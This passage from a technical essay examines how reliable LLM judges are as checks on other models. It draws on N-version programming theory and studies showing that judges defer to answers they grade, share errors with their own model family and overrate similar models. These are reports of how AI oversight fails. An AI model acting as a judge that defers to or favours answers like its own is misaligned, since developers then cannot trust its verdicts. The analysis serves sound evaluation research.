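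Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why separate work is not enough. They imagined a whole population of programmers who could have written the program. For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them whose version would fail on it. This is the difficulty of the input. Now draw two versions at random. On any particular input, the two versions fail independently of each other, so the chance that both fail is θ(*x*)². To get the overall rate of joint failure, average that square over all the inputs that the program will meet:

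$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2$$

where μ is the mean difficulty and σ² its variance. Under independence the joint rate would be μ² alone. The variance is never negative, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never come up. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications.

Suppose 20% of inputs are hard, with a difficulty of 0.8, and 80% are easy, with a difficulty of 0.05. The mean difficulty is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20, so if failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04. The actual rate is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.13, more than three times as high, even though the programmers never spoke to each other. If one version fails, the input was probably a hard one, so the chance that the other version also fails is 0.13 / 0.20, or 65%, instead of 20%.

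If the two versions are a policy and a judge, the 65% is *e*, and both solve 80% of problems. If their errors were independent and wrong answers had a 10% chance of matching (*m* = 0.1), an acceptance would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.02 = 40. With unequal difficulty, the false rejection rate falls from 20% to 0.07 / 0.80, or about 9%, but the false acceptance rate rises from 2% to 6.5%, so the ratio is about 14. An acceptance is therefore much weaker evidence that an answer is correct merely because some problems are harder than others, even if the policy and judge share no training data. A common base model can weaken that evidence further by raising *m*, which the formula for joint failure leaves out.

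The formula treats both versions as draws from one population, as two runs of the same model would be. For two different models, the joint rate is the product of their mean difficulties plus the covariance of their difficulties across problems. The covariance is smaller than the variance if different problems are hard for each model, and it is negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly. A judge from outside the policy's family might therefore be more independent than a second run of the policy, but only if the problems that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for the policy.

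Eckhardt and Lee also showed that as a system gains voters, the majority fails less often on inputs with a difficulty below 0.5 but more often on inputs above 0.5, where in the limit it always fails. In the example with hard and easy inputs, a single version fails 20% of the time and a majority of three fails 18.5% of the time. If the versions failed independently, that majority would fail only 10.4% of the time. With five versions the rate is 18.9%, slightly higher than with three, and it climbs back towards 20% as more are added. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's own examples, the best number of versions was seven. They had to invent the difficulties for such examples because hardly any data existed on how often separately written programs fail together.

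### The Knight and Leveson experiment

John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, collected such data by having 27 students, nine at Virginia and eighteen at Irvine, each write the same program. The program, part of a simplified anti-missile system, read radar echoes, checked fifteen geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students wrote in Pascal from a single specification, which Knight and Leveson had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities, and were told not to discuss the work with each other.

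Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that they would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 true-or-false outputs was wrong or the program crashed.

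Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 handled more than 99.9% of the inputs correctly. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 inputs with multiple failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 threshold for rejecting independence at the 99% level.

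The faults behind the joint failures usually came from a misunderstanding, like the mistake about Oliver's kiwis. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is sound in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. About half of the faults found involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined in their preliminary analysis all involved both universities. They suggested that compilers and ordinary testing may catch one-off slips more easily, leaving a higher proportion of shared faults.

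Avizienis and three of his former students criticized the experiment for years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson quote them as calling it a "casual programming process" with "classroom programmers", not N-version programming as UCLA practised it. The critics also said that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. They pointed to a later UCLA study of six versions, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical.

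Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were, if anything, more reliable than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They added that a count of identical faults cannot test independence, because different faults in different parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA study had published no analysis of joint failures, but a NASA-led experiment had analyzed them. It used twenty versions from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and its results led to the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson's. Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument on the narrow question of whether failures were statistically independent.

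One of the objections matters more for judges than it did for aircraft. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that Knight and Leveson were wrong to count a voting system as failed whenever most of its versions fail, because the system gives a wrong output only if the versions make *similar* errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a control system that produces no output has also failed. That is right for flight controls, but a judge whose solution differs from the policy's answer rejects that answer, and if the answer is wrong, the rejection is correct whatever the judge's own solution was. For false acceptances, Joseph's distinction is the one between *e* and *m*. Avizienis also made a conjecture about *m*, that more varied versions might give dissimilar wrong results even when they contain related faults. The 1,255 joint failures do not settle that conjecture, because Knight and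 Leveson counted any two failures on the same input, even if the outputs differed.

Knight and Leveson did not claim that voting was useless. In their reply, they put the average failure rate at 0.0007 for their single programs and 0.00004 for three-version systems, about a seventeenth as much. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's 2001 review, *Modelling software design diversity*, similarly concluded that using several versions clearly brings some gain in reliability, that researchers disagree about how much, and that the assumption of independence is untenable.

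In 2026 Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They gave the original specification to agents from five systems, and 48 of the resulting programs, in three programming languages, passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many computed the circle that passes through three points when the specification asked for the smallest circle that contains them, and this error appeared across agents and languages. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures from 387 inputs for a single program to 131, and the worst group failed on 419 inputs, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. The remaining failures were those shared by at least two of the three programs.

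### Where a match does not decide the verdict

The agreement model fits pointwise grading of problems with one right answer. In pairwise grading, a judge has to choose even when its own solution matches neither answer. At the rates in the example with independent errors, its solution matches neither in 27% of pairs with one right and one wrong answer. If the judge guesses in those cases, it picks the right answer in 83.5% of all the right-wrong pairs and the wrong one in 16.5%, a ratio of about 5. The ratio is 23 for verdicts based on a match and 1 for guesses, but a developer who sees only the winner cannot tell whether the judge guessed. When both answers end in the same number, the judge cannot use a match to choose between them.

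A judge may also check some of the policy's steps as well as its final answer. If it finds a fault in half of the wrong answers that match its own solution, and raises no false alarms, the false acceptance rate in the example with shared errors falls from 36% to 18% and the likelihood ratio doubles to 4.6. But it may not find that many, because it made the same mistakes in its own solution.

Seeing the policy's work can also make the judge's verdict weaker evidence. Suppose a judge with independent errors defers to the policy's answer in 20% of disagreements, equally often for right and wrong answers. It then passes 76% of right answers, up from 70%, but 22% of wrong ones, up from 3%. The ratio of these two pass rates falls from 23 to 3.4. An independent judge's acceptance is strong evidence only because such a judge passes so few wrong answers, and a little deference is enough to change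 that.

Even to decide whether two answers are equal, a judge has to know that 0.5 and 1/2 are the same number and how much rounding to allow. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision. When Ron and colleagues reused that function, some programs failed because they had computed an angle in a different but mathematically equivalent way, and the rounding rule treated the two forms differently in borderline cases.

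Many tasks have more than one right answer, so a mismatch with the judge's answer is weak evidence of an error. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, dropped six programming problems from their study because the problems allowed several valid outputs, which made correctness hard to assess. A judge that accepted only its own output for such a problem would reject correct programs. When the task is to write a proof, the question already states the conclusion, so every attempt ends with the same line and a matching conclusion is no evidence that the proof is valid.

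A request for study notes on American history has no single answer for the judge to work out. The judge may write its own notes and compare, but the two sets will match only to some degree, so *e* and *m* have no clear meaning. The likelihood ratio of the judge's verdict still has a clear meaning. It is the rate at which the judge passes good notes divided by the rate at which it passes bad ones. Someone other than the judge would have to decide which notes are good before the ratio could be measured.

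## Whether verdicts follow what the judge can solve

If a judge only re-solves, its verdicts should all be correct on questions it can solve. On questions it can't solve, it should fail every right answer and do no better than chance at choosing between a right and a wrong one. To check this, researchers need the judge's verdicts on each question and the answer it gives when it hasn't seen anyone else's.

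### Judges of mathematics in 2024

In *From Calculation to Adjudication*, Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report results that show why questions should be divided this way, although they did not do so themselves. They gave a judge two answers to a mathematics problem and asked whether both were right, neither was, or only one was, and if so which. Eight open models served as both judges and answerers, on problems ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. The four best judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both answers were right, and did worst when both were wrong. When exactly one was right, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave the correct verdict on 78% of the school problems and 72% of the competition problems.

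The judges also tended to side with whichever model was better at mathematics overall, even when its answer was wrong. When the weaker model had the right answer, the judges' accuracy often fell below 20%. Stephan and colleagues suspected that stronger models write more convincingly. They trained simple classifiers on the wording or grammar of the two answers, and these predicted the judges' verdicts correctly about 70% to 75% of the time.

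Re-solving could produce the same preference. If a strong model fails a problem that a weaker one solves, the problem may contain a trap that misleads strong models, and the judge may be misled too. It would then pick the stronger model's wrong answer regardless of how it was written. The classifiers don't rule this out, because an answer's style indicates which model wrote it. Even a judge that checked every step would usually favour the better model, so style would partly predict its verdicts too.

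Stephan and colleagues also had the judge solve the problem itself, then took a majority vote over its answer and the two it was comparing. When the two original answers differ, the vote goes to the one that matches the judge's own, which is what a pure re-solving judge would choose. On average, the answers that judges picked after reading both were never more accurate than this vote, so reading the two answers gave these judges no advantage over solving the problem without seeing them.

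### Questions the judge had failed

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared verdicts on questions the judge had solved with verdicts on questions it had failed. The team started with the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a benchmark introduced by Zheng and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's reference answers to these questions, and 15 of the 40 were faulty. Some had the wrong result, and others reached the right result through invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 used the right formula but wrote 3 where it needed −3, and concluded that the area was 0 and the points lay on a straight line. The area is 3, so a judge that trusted this reference would fail every right answer. Krumdick and colleagues corrected the references by hand.

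They then added BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions in 80 two-part conversations. Finance professionals wrote the questions and full worked answers, spending about an hour on each pair. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years, paying $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year, and the model must calculate the expense for the first nine months. The correct answer is $7,875, because the $21,000 total is spread evenly over the lease, regardless of how much the company has paid by then.

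Six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators marked each answer, with instructions to count it as wrong if any part was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers without a clear consensus among the annotators. Five of the six models, all general chat models, then served as judges. They could reason before giving a verdict, but the prompt without a reference only asked them to look for mistakes or compare the answers and did not ask them to solve the question. Each verdict was the majority of five runs.

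Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement between judges and annotators with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the two agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no better than chance. In the pairwise test, each pair had one right and one wrong answer, so chance agreement is about one half and a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to roughly 65% correct choices. These are the pairwise results:

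| Judge | Solved the question, no reference | Failed the question, no reference | Failed, shown its own answer | Failed, shown a human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

All five judges did worse on questions they had failed. With a correct reference, GPT-4o went from 0.30 to 0.83 on the same pairs (last column), so it had mostly lacked the right answer. This is evidence against the explanation that answers to hard questions are simply hard to compare.

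The judges were still not pure re-solvers. A pure re-solver would have a kappa of zero or less on questions it failed, and only Phi-4 did. The other four picked the right answer somewhat more often than chance. Some of this may be because Krumdick and colleagues counted a question as failed on the basis of one strictly marked answer, and the judge might have solved it on another run.

The judges also differed from a pure re-solver on questions they had solved, because they did not make full use of what they could work out. When they were shown their own earlier answers to these questions, GPT-4o improved from 0.78 to 0.86 and Phi-4 from 0.67 to 0.88. A pure re-solver would not have improved, because it would have reached the same answers anyway.

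In the pairwise test, giving a judge its own answer as the reference did not help on questions it had answered wrong, and GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.16. The prompt described the reference as "always correct", which is close to ordering the judge to act as a pure re-solver. The drop is about as large as the margins of error, but it suggests that GPT-4o had been getting some useful information from comparing the two answers and lost it when told to trust its own mistake.

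Krumdick and colleagues also had people edit the human references to keep their style but reach a wrong result. A judge with such a reference is in much the same position as one that has solved the question wrongly. On questions that GPT-4o had solved, kappa over all five judges was 0.69 with the human reference, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with a wrong one. A reference from an unrelated question did little harm, with a kappa of 0.50. The wrong references mainly caused judges to reject right answers. Judges accepted few wrong answers, presumably because few of those answers contained the same mistake as the edited reference.

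Judges did not always follow a wrong reference. In one case, the edited reference mixed up annuities and IRAs (American retirement accounts). GPT-4o flagged the reference as inaccurate and passed the correct answer. Krumdick and colleagues saw this several times, but only with GPT-4o. Most of the other answers that passed against a wrong reference passed because of simple grading errors, such as a judge claiming that the answer matched the reference when it did not.

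### The mix of right and wrong answers

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested more judges and reached a different conclusion. They used 11 models from the Llama, Gemini, Gemma and Mistral families on 21 tasks with 100 questions each. Three models, mostly smaller ones, supplied the answers, which the judges graded one at a time. On questions with definite answers, the researchers told the judge to begin by "independently solving the user question step-by-step" and then compare, although the answer it was grading was already in the prompt.

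At first the results look like those of Krumdick and colleagues. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects, the judges scored between 86 and 91 on questions they had solved and between 33 and 55 on questions they had failed. The score is F1, in percent:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where *P* is the share of passed answers that are right and *R* is the share of right answers that pass.

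F1 depends heavily on the share of answers that are right. Suppose a judge passes 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones on every question, whether or not it can solve it. If 80% of the answers are right, *P* and *R* are both 0.9 and F1 is 90. If only 20% are right, *P* falls to 0.36 and F1 to 51. The smaller models will usually also fail on questions the judge can't solve, so F1 can be much lower on those questions than on the ones it can solve, even if the judge's ability to solve a question makes no difference to its verdicts.

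Lin and colleagues therefore also separated right answers from wrong ones. The judges graded right answers well, including those to questions they had failed themselves, but graded wrong answers much less accurately. On MMLU-Pro, the share of answers they passed exceeded the share that were right by 11 to 22 percentage points. A judge that graded purely by re-solving the problems would have to share a great many errors with the models it graded to produce such a surplus.

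The most telling cases are wrong answers to questions that the judge had solved correctly on its own, because shared errors can't explain why a judge would pass them. A judge that relied only on its own solution would reject all of them and score 1. On MMLU-Pro, the judges scored between 0.46 and 0.75. Lin and colleagues describe this score as F1 in one place and accuracy in another. If it is accuracy, the judges passed between 25% and 54% of these wrong answers.

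To sum up the relationship in one number, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. For each graded answer, let *G* be 1 if the judge had solved the question, *J* be 1 if its verdict was correct, and *A* be 1 if the answer was right, and let each be 0 otherwise. The correlation between *G* and *J*, after removing the linear effect of *A* on both, is

$$r_{GJ \mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{GA}^2)(1 - r_{JA}^2)}}$$

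There are 33 such correlations, one for each of the 11 judges on each of the three datasets that Lin and colleagues discuss most. Twenty-five were below 0.3, and none was above 0.5. On MMLU-Pro, they ranged from 0.13 to 0.29.

For comparison, a pure re-solver has a partial correlation of 0.84 in the earlier example with shared errors, where the policy and the judge each solve 70% of problems. The correlation is lower under some other assumptions. Suppose the policy is right half the time, the judge solves 90% of the problems that the policy solves and 60% of the rest, and the two give the same wrong answer on 30% of the problems that both get wrong. The correlation is then 0.64, still more than twice the highest value on MMLU-Pro. Some of the gap may arise because the grading prompt is different, so a judge can reach a different answer while grading than when it solves the question on its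 own. But the gap is wide enough to show that the judges' verdicts did not simply follow from what they could solve.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to judge is "largely independent" of its ability to answer. This goes further than their evidence, because leniency can hide the connection. If a judge passes almost everything, the accuracy of its verdicts depends almost entirely on whether the answers are right, not on what the judge knows. Its partial correlation will be close to zero even if it would use its knowledge well when forced to choose.

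The pairwise results of Krumdick and colleagues suggest that judges use their own knowledge of the answer when they have to choose between two responses. In their pointwise results, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had solved and 0.16 on questions it had failed. Kappa also shifts with the share of right answers, so that gap is open to the same objection as Lin and colleagues' F1 scores. But every pair in the pairwise test had exactly one right answer, whether or not the judge had solved the question, and the gap was still large. Lin and colleagues chose pointwise grading partly because a pairwise test resembles a multiple-choice question and might not measure judging ability alone. That resemblance may explain why the judges' own knowledge showed more clearly in the pairwise test, since a lenient judge can't pass both answers.

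Lin and colleagues then tried to make judges rely more on what they could solve. They had each judge answer the question in a separate run, then put its answer into the grading prompt as the reference. The partial correlations rose by about 0.35 on average, and ranged from 0.41 to 0.59 on MMLU-Pro. When the judge had solved the question, scores on wrong answers rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97.

On questions the judge had failed, scores went down because the judge now compared right answers with its own wrong one. Whether the method helps overall therefore depends on how often the judge is right. On MMLU-Pro, the method beat the ordinary prompt once a judge could solve more than about half of the questions. Lin and colleagues expect this threshold to vary between datasets.

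### Being drawn to the answer in front of it

A judge told to solve the question first might still pass a wrong answer to a question it can solve. It may have read the policy's answer and followed the same reasoning, as GPT-4 did when it copied a miscount of integers. It may have solved the question correctly and then excused the policy's different answer. Or it may have made a mistake unrelated to the policy's answer on that run. A correct solution from an earlier run helps against all three problems, so the improvement Lin and colleagues found doesn't show how much each contributes.

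People also tend to agree with answers they have already seen. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes work by Agudo and colleagues (2024) on people who confirm or change a system's assessment. When the system showed its assessment first, people usually agreed with it blindly, even when it was wrong.

Researchers can separate this pull from errors the judge would have made anyway by having it solve the same question many times, with the policy's answer hidden in some runs and visible in others. Suppose the policy's answer for Oliver's kiwis is 185, which is wrong, and the judge also gets 185 in 60 of 100 runs with that answer hidden and in 75 of 100 with it visible. Seeing the answer then accounts for 15 of the 75 errors, and hiding it would leave the other 60.

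The data from Lin and colleagues allow a rough version of this test, with one run of each kind. When a judge passes a wrong answer to a question it solved on its own, it at least does not always make that error. When it passes a wrong answer to a question it failed, it is unclear whether the policy's answer swayed it or it would have reached that answer anyway, unless its own answer is known to be the same. Scores that only divide questions into solved and failed don't show whether the two wrong answers match, which determines whether hiding the policy's answer would help.

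The pull can also make verdicts more accurate. A judge that tends to subtract the small kiwis might notice its mistake after reading a solution that reaches 190, and then pass a right answer it would otherwise have failed. This could be one reason the judges did well at grading right answers to questions they had got wrong themselves, though plain leniency would have the same effect. In a test where most answers are right, a judge that is easily drawn to the answers it grades can look very accurate.

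A judge's acceptance still becomes weaker evidence that an answer is correct if wrong answers sway the judge as much as right ones. In the earlier example, the deferring judge accepted a fifth of the answers that differed from its own. If the scores from Lin and colleagues are accuracies, their judges accepted at least a quarter of the wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had solved.

### What might change in reasoning judges

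The judges in these three studies were general-purpose models from 2024 and early 2025, prompted to grade. None was a reasoning judge trained with rewards for correct verdicts. Newer models will also solve many of the questions these judges failed, so a judge's own error will decide the verdict on fewer questions.

Training a judge on verdicts could bring it closer to pure re-solving. If the labels come from an answer key, the judge loses reward each time it excuses a wrong answer or abandons a correct solution because of one, so both errors should become rarer. More of the remaining errors would be ones the judge makes even without seeing the policy's answer, so hiding that answer would help less. This is an inference from how the rewards work, and the results from prompted judges can't confirm it.

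RM-R1 would be a convenient judge to test because it writes its own solution between tags. Researchers could compare that solution with the ones it gives when it sees only the question. If it reaches one of the submitted wrong answers more often when it can see them, the difference measures how much they influence its solution. Researchers could also compare the tagged solution with the verdict. If RM-R1 writes 190 between the tags and then prefers the answer of 185, its verdict has not followed from its own solution.

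## How alike models' mistakes are, and what that does to checking within a family

A judge's own solutions are less useful as a check the more often they repeat the policy's mistakes. Researchers can measure this without having one model grade the other, by giving both the same questions and counting how often they make the same error.

### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how alike models' mistakes are in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. They also used 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. Finally, they had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and rated some of the pairs themselves for comparison.

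When two models both got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random guesses among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random guesses. Every pair of models on the Hugging Face questions matched more often than random guesses would, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm.

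These rates estimate *m*, the chance that a judge's wrong solution matches the wrong answer it is grading. The Helm figures also allow a rough estimate of the false acceptance rate. Two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer to about 24 of every 100 questions that at least one of them gets wrong. When both are wrong, their answers match 60% of the time, so both must be wrong on about 40 of the 100. If the models are equally accurate, each is the only one wrong on 30 of the remaining 60, so each errs on 70 in total. When one errs, the other therefore also errs 57% of the time (40 of 70) and gives the same wrong answer 34% of the time (24 of 70), which is the estimated false acceptance rate.

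A judge that graded only by re-solving the problem would therefore pass about a third of the policy's wrong answers. The rate was 36% in the earlier example with shared errors, which used invented numbers. The one-third estimate is for questions with four options, so it is probably too high for problems where the answer can be any number.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each feature of a pair adds to its match rate with the others held fixed. A shared developer added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm. A shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, the only dataset that recorded it consistently. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, the match rate rose by about 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on Helm. So on Helm, two strong models from different companies will usually share more of their wrong answers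 than two average models from the same company.

A developer's name can also be a poor guide to which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

### A similarity measure that allows for accuracy

Simple agreement is a bad measure of similarity because accurate models are often both right, and so agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed a measure called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

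CAPA starts from the observed agreement. For each question *x* in a set *D*, it multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option *o*, adds up the products, and averages over questions:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{o} p_1(o)\, p_2(o)$$

Next comes the agreement to expect from independent models that are just as accurate. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option, and question *x* has $n_x$ options, then

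$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1 - \bar p_1)(1 - \bar p_2)\, \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{1}{n_x - 1}$$

CAPA is the share of the possible extra agreement that the models actually show:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

It is 0 for independent models, 1 for models that always agree with full confidence, and negative for models that agree less than chance would predict.

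In the earlier example, policy and judge each solve 70% of 1,000 problems. If each problem has eleven options and each model puts all its probability on a single option, the expected agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.499. With independent errors, the two models agree on 499 problems, so CAPA is 0. With shared errors, they agree on 580 right answers and 108 wrong ones, so the observed agreement is 0.688 and CAPA is (0.688 − 0.499) / (1 − 0.499), or about 0.38.

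An older measure, error consistency, counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if their answers differ. It fits re-solving poorly, because a judge that reaches a different wrong answer still rejects the policy's answer. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement, but it also counts agreement on right answers, so a high CAPA value doesn't by itself give the false acceptance rate.

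### Where shared errors come from

A common base model is the easiest source of shared mistakes to see. On Helm, a Llama model that can read images and a related text-only Llama gave the same answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues' estimate also links a shared architecture to more similar mistakes, although two models can have the same architecture without sharing a base.

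Overlapping training data is harder to trace, since many developers do not publish theirs. Goel and colleagues made one small comparison that bears on it. Falcon3 comes in a transformer version, the usual design for language models, and a Mamba version, which has a different architecture. They compared the two with each other and with transformers from other developers, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the CAPA values, before and after the training that teaches a model to follow instructions:

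| Pair | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 Mamba and Mistral 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Mistral 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Among the base models, the two Falcons were the most alike despite their different architectures. Instruction tuning made every pair more alike, and it left the Falcon transformer closer to Llama and Mistral than to the other Falcon. Goel and colleagues suspect that developers tune their models on similar instruction data. If so, a judge and a policy with unrelated base models can still acquire the same tendencies late in training. These results cover only a handful of models, and none of the similarity values is large.

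Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, can also spread mistakes. If a teacher model subtracts Oliver's small kiwis, a policy and judge that both learn from its solutions may do the same. RM-R1's developers trained it to imitate judgments written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, so it could share errors with any policy that learned from those two models. A related problem, called "preference leakage", occurs when a judge favours models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) lists it among the factors behind judges' preference for their own answers. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Goel and colleagues estimate how many shared errors come from a common teacher. When Goel and colleagues studied how the similarity of models' errors changes with capability, they compared only models from different developers, partly to keep distillation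 from affecting the result.

Some questions are hard for everyone, and in Eckhardt and Lee's model this alone makes errors coincide. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and language models on everyday problems about cause and effect. Changing one word in a problem produced similar failures in both, and different models failed on the same items. Inattention and guessing could not fully explain the people's errors. Switching to another judge model would not help much with such questions, and a human judge might be misled too.

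*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and it puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, even without a shared flaw. If three good forecasters all give an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, all three miss by the same amount in the same direction. But people face the same surprises, so the gap between models and people is better evidence of a shared flaw than the models' correlation alone.

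A faulty answer key can make correct answers look like shared errors. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, a researcher will count it as a mistake they share. Krumdick and colleagues found 15 faulty references among 40 questions, so this is a real possibility. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models it tested failed the same six of 46 hard science questions, and it names flawed questions as one possible cause alongside shared training biases. The problem grows as models improve, because they make fewer real errors and faulty questions account for a larger share of their apparent ones.

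Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each model was to others in its group from different developers. In one of their more worrying results, CAPA values rose with accuracy, both on MMLU-Pro and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. To see whether hard questions explained the trend, they sorted the questions by how many models answered them correctly. Similarity was roughly the same at every level of difficulty and only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so difficulty does not seem to be the main cause. The trend was steeper among instruction-tuned models, which again points to similar data late in training as a cause.

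Both research groups found, using different measures, that better models share more mistakes. A more capable judge will produce fewer wrong solutions, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes may match those of an equally capable policy.

### Scores from a judge with similar errors

To see how shared errors affect grading, Kim and colleagues used the answers of one model, the judge, as the answer key for all the others. An answer passed if it matched the judge's, so the judge graded purely by re-solving the problem. The judges were the most accurate model from each developer on Helm and from each architecture on Hugging Face.

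The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. They tended to overrate models from their own developer or with their own architecture most. In an invented example, a judge gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. A weaker model gets 400 wrong, including 170 of the judge's 200. When both are wrong, their answers match 60% of the time. The judge passes the 102 wrong answers that match its own and fails the 30 right answers to questions that only it got wrong, so it overrates the model by 7.2 percentage points. A stronger model gets 120 wrong, including 90 of the judge's 200. At the same match rate, the judge passes 54 wrong answers and fails 110 right ones, so it underrates the model by 5.6 points.

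Such a judge narrows the gaps between models' scores, and it can rank a weak model from its own family above a better one from another family. Kim and colleagues recommend testing each pair of judge and model on questions with known answers before trusting the scores.

Goel and colleagues tested judges that read the answers. They found 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without their options, and asked 39 models each question with and without the options. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the free-form answers as right or wrong, without an answer key.

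Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small member of its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen got 41% right and the Llama 51%. The judge overrated both models, but it overrated the small Qwen by enough to rank it above the Llama.

Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Much of this comes from accuracy, because a good model deserves a higher score and also resembles a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge, with mostly weaker ones for the larger judges. They point out that this doesn't prove similarity causes the higher scores, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also changing its capability.

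### Self, family and stranger

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied which models' answers a judge checks best. They tested 37 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Three were puzzles they generated themselves: Sudoku, matrix multiplication, and 3SAT (a logic puzzle). The others covered school and competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science, and general knowledge in the sciences and social sciences.

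Accuracy can make a useless judge look good. If 90% of a policy's answers are right, a judge that passes everything is right 90% of the time and improves nothing. Lu and colleagues therefore measured what they call verifier gain:

$$\text{gain} = \text{precision} - \text{policy accuracy}$$

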